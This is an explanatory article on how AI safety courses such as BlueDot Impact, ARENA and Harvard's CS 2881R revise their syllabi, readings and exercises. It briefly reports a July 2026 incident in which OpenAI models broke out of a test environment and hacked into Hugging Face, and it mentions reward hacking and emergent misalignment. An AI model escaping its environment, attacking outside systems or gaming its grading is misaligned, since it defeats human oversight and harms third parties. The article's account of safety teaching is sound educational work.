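# Keeping AI safety course materials up to date: living syllabi and versioned open curricula

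## What a living syllabus is and which courses have one

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Nonprofits, student groups and universities now offer courses in it. Much of the material they teach is only a few years old, and some is only a few months old, so a syllabus soon goes out of date if nobody revises it. Some course teams therefore continually revise their reading lists, exercises and session plans, and publish them for anyone to use.

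ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches programming skills needed for AI safety research, had to change its plan after its second run, in May and June 2023. Participants had spent four days on a chapter called "Training at Scale", on training large models across many processors. O'Rourke and McDougall report that participants gave the chapter a median of 5 out of 10 for how well its material was structured, compared with 9 for the chapter on transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) and how to interpret their inner workings. Some participants said that ready-made software libraries hid the details they had come to learn. O'Rourke and McDougall suspected that too few people had tested the material beforehand, and decided to break up the chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere.

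ARENA's (2026) outline for its autumn 2026 programme has no such chapter. Unlike the 2023 plan, it has a week on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Its week on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, includes GRPO, a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. With better feedback in 2023, ARENA would have caught the weak chapter sooner, but it could not have included GRPO in that year's plan.

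### What counts as a living syllabus

A living syllabus is a public course plan that its maintainers expect to keep revising. They are responsible for correcting and updating the published curriculum, which consists of the course's readings, exercises and session plans.

University teachers have used the phrase for a more private practice. *How a living syllabus can lead to continual improvement in a course*, by Ward, describes how Ashley Herda, who teaches exercise science at the University of Kansas, sets aside a copy of the syllabus at the start of each semester. Herda corrects it immediately where students find it unclear, and adds marginal notes for the next time the course runs, such as when an assignment took far less time than planned. Ohio State University's *Creating and Using a Flexible Syllabus* recommends an online plan that instructors can change from week to week, alongside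 the traditional syllabus that the university needs for approvals and records. AI safety course teams have adopted both practices and also publish their plans, so people who will never enrol can read the current version, run the course themselves, and complain about errors.

Unlike a living syllabus, a textbook is fixed once it is printed. Corrections wait for a new edition, and owners of the old one do not receive them. Recorded lectures go out of date in the same way. A lecture recorded in September 2025 on how companies train language models will always describe the methods of that time, which makes it less useful to beginners as those methods change. A list of links can be kept current, but it is not a syllabus unless someone has decided what a newcomer should read first, how long it should take, and what a group should do with it afterwards.

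Maintainers often say that they expect to revise their materials. Roth calls the readings for *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, a "working list". *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) goes further, with a commitment from the organisers to move the materials to a continuously maintained website, to add, remove and modify modules, and to link each significantly updated version from the original post. About 20 people helped to develop those materials for the course's April 2026 run.

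Headings are poor evidence of whether a course has been revised. The student group MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week reading group with a new plan each term. Its spring plan, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), has a unit titled "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". For the summer plan, the group renamed the unit "Trends & Timelines" but left its description unchanged. Someone judging whether the unit had kept up to date would have to compare the readings.

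The parts of a course plan age at different speeds. The website goes out of date soonest, because it carries dates and deadlines and old text is easily left in from one announcement to the next. ARENA's call for its autumn 2026 programme still offered lessons in using "GPT-3 and 4", models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023. Reading lists age when newer work supersedes an item or a link breaks. When Boaz Barak put the first lecture of Harvard's AI safety course online, a reader commented on *boazbarak's Shortform* that the link to a 2016 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky was already dead. Exercises can stop working while their ideas remain sound, because they run on software that other people keep changing. The session plan tends to last longest. Cambridge organisers chose reading at home followed by a small discussion group for their online course in 2021, and their successors still use that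 format.

### How a team records a change

Course teams can borrow the tools software developers use to track changes to shared files. A repository is a folder in which a version-control program, most commonly Git, records every saved change to the files. Each saved change is called a commit, and it stores the new state of the files, the author's name, the date and a short message about what changed.

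Suppose that week 3 of a course has an overview of interpretability from 2022 as a core reading, one that every participant must do. A facilitator, the person who leads a group's discussions, notices that participants keep asking about methods the overview leaves out, and finds a newer one that covers them. The facilitator starts a branch, a parallel line of work in the repository, so that nobody using the main plan meets a half-finished edit. On the branch, one line of the week 3 file goes and another takes its place:

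```
- Core reading: interpretability overview (2022), 40 minutes
+ Core reading: interpretability overview (2026), 35 minutes
```

The facilitator saves this as a commit and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before accepting. The maintainer sees the old and new lines together and remembers that one of the week's discussion questions depends on a diagram in the old overview. The facilitator rewrites the question in a second commit, and the maintainer merges the branch into the main plan. The 2022 line is gone from the plan but remains in the history, so a later team can restore it or look up what earlier participants read. The maintainer can also label the whole repository, for example "spring 2026", to mark a version of the curriculum that other people can name, cite and return to.

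Git's history includes every corrected comma, and a facilitator with ten minutes before a session won't search it. The team therefore keeps a changelog for facilitators, a dated list of what changed between versions, ideally with the reasons. An entry for the example might be: "14 March. Week 3: new core reading on interpretability, because the old one left out recent methods. Question 2 rewritten to match."

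A changelog needs no special software. *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026), the page for one AI safety course, has three dated updates at the top. The entry for the first assignment shows that the deadline moved twice, from 20 February to 28 February and then to 3 March, but gives no reason for the changes.

### The three main cases

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs the largest of the three programmes. It began in 2021 with reading groups at the University of Cambridge. One group, which read technical papers, struggled to keep newcomers because they lacked the background to follow, and its experienced members tired of explaining the same basics. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, compiled an introductory curriculum, and Dewi Erwan organised a course around it. They called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning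 AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By late 2021, a single run of the course had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls taking on the AI safety courses that year alongside research, which the courses soon crowded out. The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 in response to demand. BlueDot Impact explained at the time that its founders were the team mainly responsible for earlier runs and wanted an organisation dedicated to this work.

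BlueDot Impact's current technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. It is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers who already know roughly how developers train language models. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then meet by video for two hours with an AI safety expert as facilitator. They meet in cohorts of about eight people, who stay together for the whole course. BlueDot also teaches AI strategy, AI governance and biosecurity. Its staff have revised the safety curriculum repeatedly since Ngo's version, with large changes in 2024. They have also published it for people who want to study alone, so the main benefits of getting a place are the discussion and the contacts. On its 2026 pages, BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million in total. One of its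 summary pages still has older figures, 5,000 people and $35 million, so any figure quoted for its size should include a date.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches mostly through code. Its main predecessor is MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. For the 2023 round, O'Rourke and McDougall drew on MLAB's material, a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, and feedback from ARENA's first round. They based much of the interpretability chapter on open-source material by Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. Participants work through exercise sets in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. Each set consists of guided programming tasks on one topic and usually takes a day or two. In the last week, participants do a small research project.

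ARENA expected to take around 30 people for the ninth round of its bootcamp, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. ARENA says the seventh round ran from 5 January to 6 February, so the team fitted three rounds and a new release of the exercises into 2026.

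Far more people encounter the ARENA curriculum outside the bootcamp. It is open to anyone, and by the time of the 2023 report, an online group for people studying it independently had over 300 members. Another bootcamp, ML4Good, had already asked to use parts of it. In 2026 TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, offered the curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks to people in the Asia-Pacific region who work or study during the week. A group like this runs its own local copy of the curriculum, so a mistake that ARENA corrects in London may remain in that copy.

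Harvard's CS 2881R, first taught in autumn 2025, is more closely tied to a single instructor than the other two courses are. The instructor, Barak, is a Harvard computer scientist and a member of the technical staff at OpenAI. Months before the first round, he was still unsure of the content and asked for ideas online in *Call for suggestions*. That summer, in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he listed nineteen questions and warned that the class would probably not get to many of them. In *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) planned thirteen graduate-level lectures and left the student experiments for several of them "to be determined".

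In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant reports that 274 people filled in an interest form for the first round, more than the course could seat. Applicants then had to replicate a published result on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. The teaching assistant sent a survey to 69 students, while the official evaluation by Harvard (2025) gives a course audience of 65. Four teaching fellows worked with Barak.

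Outsiders can see the syllabus, the lecture videos, and the students' papers and posters. Guest speakers may refuse to be recorded, and a few students felt that the cameras made people less candid about controversial subjects, problems that don't arise with a published reading list. Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. By October, Barak (2026) had posted students' notes on that term's first six lectures. The latest of these lectures was John Schulman's on 8 October, which covered grading and reward hacking, where some models earn a high score without doing the intended task.

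Much of the plan depends on which guests Barak can persuade to come. Those confirmed for 2025 included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, but Barak conceded in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he had more success inviting people at OpenAI. Another university that copied the schedule would have to replace many of these guests. The head teaching assistant thinks a very similar course could still be worthwhile without famous guests if the staff are willing to spend the time on it.

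## Choosing how often to revise

Course teams revise their material at very different rates. They can edit it during a round, which is one complete run of the course, or wait until the round ends. They can rewrite it once a year, publish large releases at irregular intervals, or replace the old plan with a new one. Frequent changes keep the material closer to current research, but facilitators and outside groups need a plan that stays the same long enough for them to prepare.

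| Rhythm | What it catches | What it disrupts | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits during a round | Broken links, unclear instructions, activities that overrun | Facilitators' notes, and participants' preparation if readings change | Teams in daily contact with their facilitators |
| Revision between rounds | Sessions that several cohorts disliked, research from the past few months | Outside groups partway through the old plan | Courses with several rounds a year |
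| Yearly rewrite | Shifts in what researchers consider important | Little during term, but the plan can be a year old before anyone revisits it | University courses that run once a year |
| Occasional large release | Faults in exercises that share software or build on one another | Everyone who runs a local copy, all at once | Large collections of code with many outside users |
| Full rebuild | A course with the wrong scope or audience | Almost everything, for months | Teams that could update every reading and still have the wrong course |

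### Edits during a round

BlueDot Impact edited its session plans while its March 2024 alignment course was running. Its *Template Session Plan* (2024) is a shared document with timed activities for each meeting, which facilitators copied into a separate document for their own cohort. BlueDot asked them to wait until just before the session to copy it, because staff frequently improved the plans. Facilitators could suggest changes in a Slack channel. Each discussion session ended with 15 minutes of reflection, when participants typed their takeaways and any feedback into a table. If a cohort that met on Monday found an activity confusing, staff could fix it before another cohort met on Thursday.

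Small topical details are easy to change this way. In the first session's role-play, a fictional company had secretly built a powerful AI system by extending Q*, an OpenAI project that was then the subject of rumours. Such a reference dates quickly, but staff can replace it in a minute without affecting the rest of the session.

Late changes to readings and exercises do more damage. Participants wrote answers to exercises before each meeting and used them in the discussion. In the second session, they taught each other about cases of AI misbehaviour they had researched at home. If staff had replaced that activity on the morning of the session, everyone would have arrived with the wrong preparation. The reading group at MIT AI Alignment sets no work outside its weekly meetings, so its organisers could swap a reading on the day without wasting participants' time.

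Facilitators also prepare for sessions. In August 2026, Chris Strahle, who leads biosecurity discussions for BlueDot Impact, described first skimming the session plan to see where the session is heading, then annotating a personal copy while doing the readings. Strahle also writes answers to the exercises in advance, which makes it easier to challenge what participants say. Two days before the session, Strahle reminds them to prepare. If an exercise has several options, participants divide them up at the end of the previous session.

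Preparing this way is hard to combine with copying the plan at the last moment. A facilitator who annotates the plan on Sunday and copies the latest version on Tuesday has to compare the two, move the notes across, and write a new answer wherever a question has changed. Under the terms in BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, one payment per session covers both preparation and discussion, so preparing twice earns nothing extra. Waiting until Tuesday avoids the duplicate work but leaves little time to think about the activities. Strahle was writing about a different course two years later, so this is a likely difficulty, not one that facilitators reported in March 2024.

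The difficulty grows with the number of cohorts a facilitator runs. According to the job advert *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, BlueDot's ordinary facilitators guide one or two cohorts, while its Teaching Fellows support five to ten and help develop the curriculum and session plans. A fellow with ten cohorts might run two versions of the same session in one week, but would probably know why the plan had changed.

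Maintainers can set cut-off dates and still keep most of the benefit of quick edits. They could stop changing the readings and exercises once participants receive them, and the activities two days before the first cohort meets. After each cut-off, they would correct only errors and briefly note each correction in the facilitators' channel.

Some demand for rapid updating comes from outside AI safety. In *A new college course proposal, "Living AI"*, VandeHei (2026), who writes for the news company Axios, called for every college student to take a constantly updated course on AI each semester, with the week's news as a starting point for debate. This is one employer's wish, and VandeHei does not explain who would update the course.

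### Revising between rounds or less often

Between rounds, a team can change the readings, exercises and activities at the same time so that they still fit together. BlueDot replaced its March 2024 session plans with improved ones for a June round, and recommended the new plans to outside groups unless they were already strictly following the March curriculum. The March course had an opening session, about seven weeks of discussions and four weeks of projects, which left staff little time before the June round. They must have written much of the June material while participants were still working through the old version.

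In the job advert *AI Governance Specialist* (2023), BlueDot planned to run a new iteration of its courses every month in the first half of 2024, compared with every three to four months in 2023, so that it could teach more people and learn faster from each attempt. Another advert, *AI Safety Specialist*, describes a 2024 schedule in which each of three courses ran every four months. The two figures roughly agree if the monthly target covered all the courses together, since three courses on a four-month cycle make nine rounds a year. To tell how often a team revises a particular course, readers need to know whether its figure counts that course alone or all its courses together.

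A university course usually runs once a year, so the summer before term is the natural time to revise it. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), for example, has a new autumn schedule alongside an archive of the previous year's. A yearly rewrite gives the instructor time to reconsider the order of topics as well as individual readings. However, an instructor who doesn't change the plan after August will not include a result from September until the following autumn.

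Large releases make sense for programming exercises such as ARENA's, where one set may depend on code or concepts from another. The team can test the whole collection together before publishing it. Outside groups then have a single date for updating their local copies, and can try the new version before their participants arrive. But they may have to use material with known faults for longer, unless the maintainers issue small corrections between releases.

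### BlueDot's rebuild in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. BlueDot Impact wrote in a 2025 post about its plans that o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning had surprised even experts. Its staff reviewed their courses and decided they were not comprehensive enough for the progress they now expected.

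They read published work on AI safety strategy and interviewed more than 50 experts. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how quickly the most advanced capabilities would spread to people who would misuse them. They also asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Experts who were most worried about misuse suggested central government control over the training and deployment of AI, while those who mainly feared a concentration of power suggested decentralised training and efforts to make society more resilient.

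BlueDot chose a framework with room for both views. Defence in depth is the engineering practice of using several independent safeguards, so that when one fails, others still work. A nuclear reactor, for instance, has a containment vessel as well as backup cooling. BlueDot divided work on AI into five layers:

- preventing the training of dangerous models
- detecting dangerous capabilities and actions
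- constraining what dangerous systems can do
- withstanding the harm that they attempt
- adapting to a society with AGI

These layers need people with very different skills, including treaty negotiators, interpretability researchers, biosecurity experts and economists. This is the best argument for a rebuild over an ordinary revision. Adding newer papers would have improved the alignment course for its existing audience without making it a course for treaty negotiators.

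BlueDot's plan had three levels. The lowest was Future of AI, a two-hour introduction open to everyone. The middle level had four foundational courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people who build protective infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers. The top level was advanced courses, which BlueDot left to specialists it had yet to hire. It intended to launch the foundational courses first, starting in late 2025, and the rest over the following year.

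BlueDot published this account partly to recruit those specialists. It did not name the experts or the readings that had fallen short, so outsiders cannot tell whether thoroughly revising the existing courses would have been enough.

A rebuild can also leave a gap in teaching. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a short version of the old alignment course, had its final round in February 2025, about seven months before applications closed for an early round of AGI Strategy. BlueDot Impact maintained some older material in the meantime, including its *Governance Course* (2025), which was last updated in April 2025 according to a notice on the course.

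Redesigning a single course can take much less time. In another job advert, *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, BlueDot says Luke Drago redesigned the governance curriculum in his first month on staff, then cut the course from 12 weeks to 5. BlueDot wrote the advert to attract applicants, so it may understate how long the redesign took.

### What had launched by late 2026

Three of the four planned foundational courses were running by late 2026. AGI Strategy was taking applications by September 2025, and a participant's page about BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course also dates from that year. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) listed both in February 2026, along with AI Governance and Biosecurity. The plan had no separate biosecurity course, but BlueDot had taught the subject since 2023, and it belongs to the layer on withstanding harm.

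Neither Landes's list nor BlueDot Impact's online list in July 2026 included Defensive Engineering. The July list included the two-hour introduction and a 30-hour project course, in which participants make a technical contribution to AI safety with weekly mentoring. The project course is the closest match to the advanced level in the original plan.

BlueDot Impact put at least one of the new courses online before finishing it. In May 2026, three of the five debates in one unit of *Frontier AI Governance* still had "[wip]", for work in progress, in their titles. AI Safety Montréal's local version of the course, which follows BlueDot's September 2026 update, offers a choice between only the other two. BlueDot lengthened the course from 25 hours in the July list to 40 hours by December. Publishing early gave people the finished units sooner, but anyone studying alone in May would have found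 incomplete lessons.

BlueDot Impact soon changed its introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, as well. In April 2026, the fourth unit was "Defence in Depth", with lessons on three of the layers. By September, BlueDot Impact had replaced it with "Strategies for the AGI Transition", which includes lessons on pacing AI development and on objections to the strategies. Defence in depth, the framework behind the rebuild, had therefore been the title of a unit for about a year at most.

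The September version also had a lesson on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* discussed the attack shortly after it became public. BlueDot added the lesson within about two months, while a team that rewrote its course every January would have taken six.

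BlueDot Impact's courses probably still run at least monthly, though it does not give a current figure. It launched monthly courses in 2025, according to its *About us* page, and it asked for courses every one to four weeks in its advert for a senior governance specialist. By December 2026, the pages for AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and Frontier AI Governance no longer gave fixed dates. Applicants state when they are free, and BlueDot tries to match them with one of many groups across time zones. Each course takes five or six days at the intensive pace, or the same number of weeks part-time.

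With so many groups, there may no longer be a gap between rounds when staff can revise the course. They can usually delay a change until an intensive group finishes, but by then a part-time group may be halfway through its five weeks, and changing a shared reading would affect that group mid-round. Staff could avoid this by letting each group keep the version it started with.

### How fast a reading list goes out of date

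The effect of different rhythms is easier to see with numbers. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement of any real course. Suppose that a curriculum has 80 items, counting readings and exercises, and that each has a 4% chance per month of needing replacement. At the end of every cycle, the team checks all 80 and replaces those that are out of date. If a cycle lasts T months, the expected share out of date just before the revision is:

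1 − exp(−0.04T)

The term exp(−0.04T) is the share that is still sound after T months. Averaged over the whole cycle, the outdated share is:

1 − (1 − exp(−0.04T)) / (0.04T)

Both formulas spread the 4% evenly through the month. Counting in whole months gives almost the same result, 39% instead of 38% after a year.

| Months between revisions | Out of date just before revision | Average over the cycle | Replacements per year |
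|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% (3 items) | 2% (2 items) | 38 |
| 3 | 11% (9 items) | 6% (5 items) | 36 |
| 6 | 21% (17 items) | 11% (9 items) | 34 |
| 12 | 38% (30 items) | 21% (16 items) | 30 |

A team that moves from yearly to quarterly revision cuts the average number of outdated items from 16 to 5. Monthly revision lowers the average by only about three more, and the team has to check the whole list twelve times a year instead of four. The number of replacements changes much less. It is lowest with yearly revision because the team skips some items that a quarterly team would add and then replace within the year.

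The formulas unrealistically assume the same constant rate for every item. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, another local version of a BlueDot course, lists 27 core readings for November and December 2026. Of the 25 with dates, 20 are from 2025 or 2026. All seven readings in the unit on strategies are that recent. The unit on pathways to harm still has three essays from 2019 to 2022, including Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like". In this course at least, general arguments about how AI could go wrong have lasted longer than proposals for what to do about it.

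Suppose half of the 80 items go out of date at a rate of 1% a month and the other half at 7%. The average is still 4%, but after a year about 11% of the slow half and 57% of the fast half are out of date. A team could then check the fast half every quarter and the slow half once a year.

The example also assumes that items go out of date independently of one another. A team that revises yearly would then find about 26 to 35 outdated items in roughly two years out of three. If items tend to go out of date together, the long-run average can stay the same, but the team might find very few outdated items in one year and most of the list outdated in another.

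Both assumptions fail during a burst of change, because the rate jumps and many items go out of date for the same reason. If one announcement makes 20 of the 80 items obsolete, participants in a course revised yearly would use those items for six months on average, and for nearly twelve if the announcement came just after a revision. With quarterly revisions, the average would be six weeks.

A team can agree in advance what would justify an unscheduled revision, such as a new kind of model or an incident that participants are bound to ask about. Staff could then replace the affected items within weeks and leave the rest until the next scheduled revision. This partial update would not have been enough for BlueDot after o3, because its staff had decided that the courses covered too little and needed to reach more kinds of people.

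## Deciding what to change between rounds

Once a team has settled how often to revise, it has to decide which readings, exercises and activities to change each time. BlueDot Impact's alignment course is a useful example because it ran three times in 2024, in March, June and October, and staff published detailed reviews of the first two rounds. Adam Jones, who developed the curriculum, wrote most of the reviews. BlueDot Impact meant the March review mainly for its own staff, but also for people running local versions of the course, who could copy what had worked and avoid the mistakes.

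### From ratings to decisions

Participants rated each reading out of 5 on the course website and could add a comment. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that core readings averaged 4.35 across 6,118 ratings, and that 91% of them averaged above 4.0. Core and optional material together averaged 4.27 across 8,400 ratings, so the optional material alone must have averaged about 4.1.

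When nearly everything scores above 4, ratings are mainly useful for finding the few readings that participants liked least. Jones named four:

| Reading | Average | What BlueDot did after March |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: The chip maker that became an AI superpower | 3.7 | Removed it |
| What is mechanistic interpretability? | 3.7 | Asked publicly for a better introduction |
| How to get feedback | 3.8 | Kept it, having found no better text that taught the same points |
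| Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning | 3.9 | Kept it, for the same reason |

If these were the only core readings that averaged 4.0 or below, the course had about 44 core readings, with roughly 140 ratings each. With that many ratings, a half-point gap is worth taking seriously, but a gap of a tenth of a point could easily be chance.

Jones also read the comments, because a maintainer can't learn from a low average what is wrong with a text. About as many very low ratings came from people who found a text too easy as from people who found it too hard, sometimes for the same text. Jones concluded that the level was about right and decided not to split the course by technical skill. Most of the other very low ratings came from one participant, though a maintainer who looked only at averages might have thought they came from several. Jones went through that person's feedback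 and corrected some of BlueDot's own articles.

Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes having to regularly export the ratings as spreadsheets and read them by hand, because the course website did not sync properly with the tools staff used to design courses. The website also lost participants' exercise answers. Many people then kept their answers to themselves, so Jones could no longer use them to check whether the questions were clear.

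To decide what to change in the discussion activities, BlueDot watched recordings of its lead cohorts, which met before the others. In one activity, participants voted on statements about AI and then argued about them. Participants in the lead cohorts agreed too much, so staff tried different statements during the week. The recordings and written feedback also showed that small cohorts wanted more whole-group discussion, while large ones wanted more time in breakout rooms. Because no single session plan could suit both, BlueDot told facilitators more clearly that they could adjust the timings.

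Facilitators' skill at asking questions made a large difference to the discussions. Jones found that asking how to improve a safety proposal was generally more productive than asking why it might fail, and added prompts of this kind to the session plans. A couple of facilitators wanted easier papers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to check directly. BlueDot agreed, and had already written its own introduction to the subject because it could find no good alternative.

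At the end of the course, BlueDot sent a survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who dropped out. In 63% of responses, people named the resources and exercises among the most valuable parts. The most common complaint, in 16%, was about faults in the course website. Another 6% wanted more technical content, and 3% found the course too intense or the estimated reading times too short. Jones added optional technical exercises to three sessions and removed core readings from the heaviest ones. Another 1% thought the course focused too much on careers. Jones left that unchanged because helping people into careers in the field is part of BlueDot's purpose.

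With all this in hand, staff had to decide about each item. The March decisions suggest some working rules:

- Keep a low-rated reading if participants need what it teaches and no better text exists.
- Remove or replace a reading if the course can do without it, or if a better one turns up.
- Shorten a session if participants cannot finish the preparation in the time advertised.
- Write or commission a new text if several searches have failed.

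BlueDot needed a new text for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal components do. Searching had become less rewarding by then, since Jones had found surprisingly few good introductions to several core topics. The language models of early 2024 usually recommended texts that did not exist. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, from a later version of the course, puts the organisation's own introduction first and makes the low-rated article optional.

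Optional readings mattered much less. Few had more than 20 recorded readers, apart from former core readings and those that an exercise referred to. Jones took this as a reason to spend most of the effort on core readings, but hesitantly, because those readers might be the most committed participants, and others may have read the texts without marking them as done.

Jones published the March review on 2 July 2024, two weeks after the first June cohort met. Staff therefore made their main decisions for June before the full review appeared, and a team with a similar schedule can expect to do the same.

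### What changed in June

BlueDot Impact explained its main changes for the June round in a post that served as an informal changelog. It removed week 0, an introduction to machine learning with readings and exercises but no discussion. Participants had to complete it in the same week as their icebreaker meeting, and many confused the two. BlueDot moved the essential material into week 1 and made some of the rest optional. Week 1 was then too full, so BlueDot moved some of its content to week 2.

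BlueDot also added a new session 5, covering adversarial robustness (a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and AI control (precautions meant to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to get around them). BlueDot had taught control in the governance week, where it fitted poorly and took time from a crowded subject. Participants had asked about robustness and unlearning, which were both active areas of research. The extra session also brought the course to eight learning sessions, like most of BlueDot's others, though that doesn't justify the choice of topics.

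Participants now stayed in their original cohorts for the projects. In March, BlueDot had regrouped them by subject so that people with similar projects could help each other. Instead, participants lost touch with people they had met every week, and some had to find a new meeting time. BlueDot kept most of the course because the feedback had been good. It mentioned in a footnote that it had also replaced specific readings and updated exercises to reflect three months of progress in the field, but did not list these changes.

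Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in March. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%. The share of all participants who produced a high-quality project therefore rose from 15% to 28%. However, attendance at the last learning session fell to 67%.

In BlueDot's review of the June round, Jones says that attendance at session 8 fell to 67%, from 71% in March. In the July review, Jones gives different March figures, 74% for session 7 and 54% for session 8. June's session 8 has to be compared with March's session 7, because the new session 5 pushed the later sessions back. According to BlueDot Impact's March plans, session 7 was about contributing to AI alignment and session 8 was the first project session. The 71% is probably a recalculated version of the 74%, since it is far from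 54%. Jones does not explain the difference, but counting a few more people as participants would be enough to produce it. Attendance fell by either four or seven percentage points, depending on which March figure is used.

Jones thought the extra week had probably caused the fall in attendance, but it can hardly explain all of the fall. In March, attendance dropped by only one percentage point between sessions 6 and 7, from 75% to 74%. At that rate, another week would have lowered attendance by about a point. The new session might have put people off and caused a larger drop, but participants gave every reading in it an average rating above 4.

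### Why the June results are hard to interpret

Project completion rose from 36% to 50% when BlueDot Impact kept cohorts together, but it changed several other things about the projects at the same time. It provided templates for proposals and write-ups, set more explicit goals and check-ins, tightened the requirements for feedback between participants, and showed them successful projects from March. Any of these changes could have produced the whole rise, and one may even have lowered completion while the others made up for it. Comparing the two rounds can't show how much each change contributed.

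The participants were also different people, and BlueDot had recruited some of them with new advertisements. Staff, their contacts and some facilitators had judged the earlier projects, but for June BlueDot advertised for judges and tested them. Part of the improvement in quality could therefore be due to different marking.

Some separate evidence supports keeping cohorts together. BlueDot had already tried it on its governance course, where an early analysis suggested that more people continued into the project phase. March participants and facilitators had also complained about the regrouping without being asked about it specifically. This evidence suggests the change was worth making, though nobody can say how much of the 14-point rise it accounts for.

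BlueDot Impact describes a randomized test of whether staff comments on proposals in the project phase were worth the time. Staff could review only about half of the proposals anyway, so they chose 41 at random to review and left the other 40 to the usual feedback from cohorts and facilitators. Of the participants whose proposals staff had reviewed, 78% submitted a project, compared with 85% of the others. Judges rated 49% of the reviewed group's projects as high-quality and 60% of the other group's. None of the differences was statistically significant. BlueDot had expected at least a small benefit, and concluded that it should stop giving this feedback or give it very differently.

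Because selection was random, the two groups should have differed only by chance before the feedback. With so few projects, though, chance differences could still mask a sizeable effect. A rough calculation from the submission rates puts the effect of feedback between a 24-point drop and a 10-point rise. The test is good evidence against a large benefit, which may be all that staff needed to know before giving up a time-consuming task.

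Most course teams could not test smaller changes this way. A team would need about 190 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 36% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 1,500 per group for a rise from 36% to 41%. It would need even more if whole cohorts received the change together, because members of a cohort influence one another.

A quicker check is to see which complaints recur. In both rounds, participants said that the reading times were too short, that the website lost their answers, and that the interpretability readings were too hard. BlueDot's changes after March, if any, had not yet fixed these problems. This check doesn't measure the size of an effect, but a small team can do it in an afternoon.

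### What ratings cannot detect

A rating measures whether readers liked a text or found it useful, but not whether it is still correct. Most participants on an introductory course are new to the subject, so they can tell that an explanation is confusing but not that researchers abandoned the method a year ago. A clear, entertaining but outdated article can therefore score 4.6 while an accurate but difficult one scores 3.8. A team that replaces only its lowest-rated readings would keep the outdated article.

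BlueDot Impact was aware of part of this problem, and treated higher ratings as an improvement only if participants were still learning what the course set out to teach. In June, the interpretability session had the highest ratings but also the most complaints, and several participants suggested splitting it in two. People who struggle with a reading may skip it or leave the course before they rate it. About a third of the participants were no longer attending by the last learning session, so the later ratings came largely from people the course suited.

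The core readings in that unit included "Zoom In", a 2020 article about the inner workings of an image-recognition network. Its age alone is no reason to drop it, since a course may want to show where an idea began. But a participant who enjoyed the article could not tell BlueDot which of its claims later researchers had confirmed or revised.

Checking what participants remember does not show whether a reading is out of date either. In interviews during the June round, BlueDot Impact asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. They had studied it about eight weeks earlier. Most gave a correct but vague account, and few could describe how the judgements reach the model. Interviews like these are much better evidence of learning than a rating out of 5. But if the reading had been out of date, a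 participant who remembered it perfectly would have passed with an outdated answer.

Feedback can be just as misleading about whole topics. After June 2024, BlueDot Impact considered dropping AI control because participants had found it the least relevant topic in its session, the course did not build on it later, and good readings were scarce. But BlueDot now lists control among the main techniques in its Technical AI Safety course, and *Unit 4* of its AGI Strategy course included an introduction to control as a core reading. Participants in 2024 judged fairly how well the topic fitted that session, but their comments were a poor guide to how much the field would come to care about it.

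The alignment course is the clearest example. Participants had rated it highly round after round, but BlueDot Impact judged it too narrow when it rebuilt its courses in 2025, a problem that ratings of the existing readings could not have revealed.

Expert review can find such faults earlier. A maintainer could send each session to someone who works on its topic, along with a short statement of what participants should learn. It is better to ask which claims a newcomer would have to unlearn, and what has happened since the reading came out that would change its conclusion, because asking whether the list is good invites experts to recommend their favourite papers. Facilitators can do some of this review every week if the session plan has a place to note where they had to correct a reading. They already know the material and hear which mistakes participants have picked up from it.

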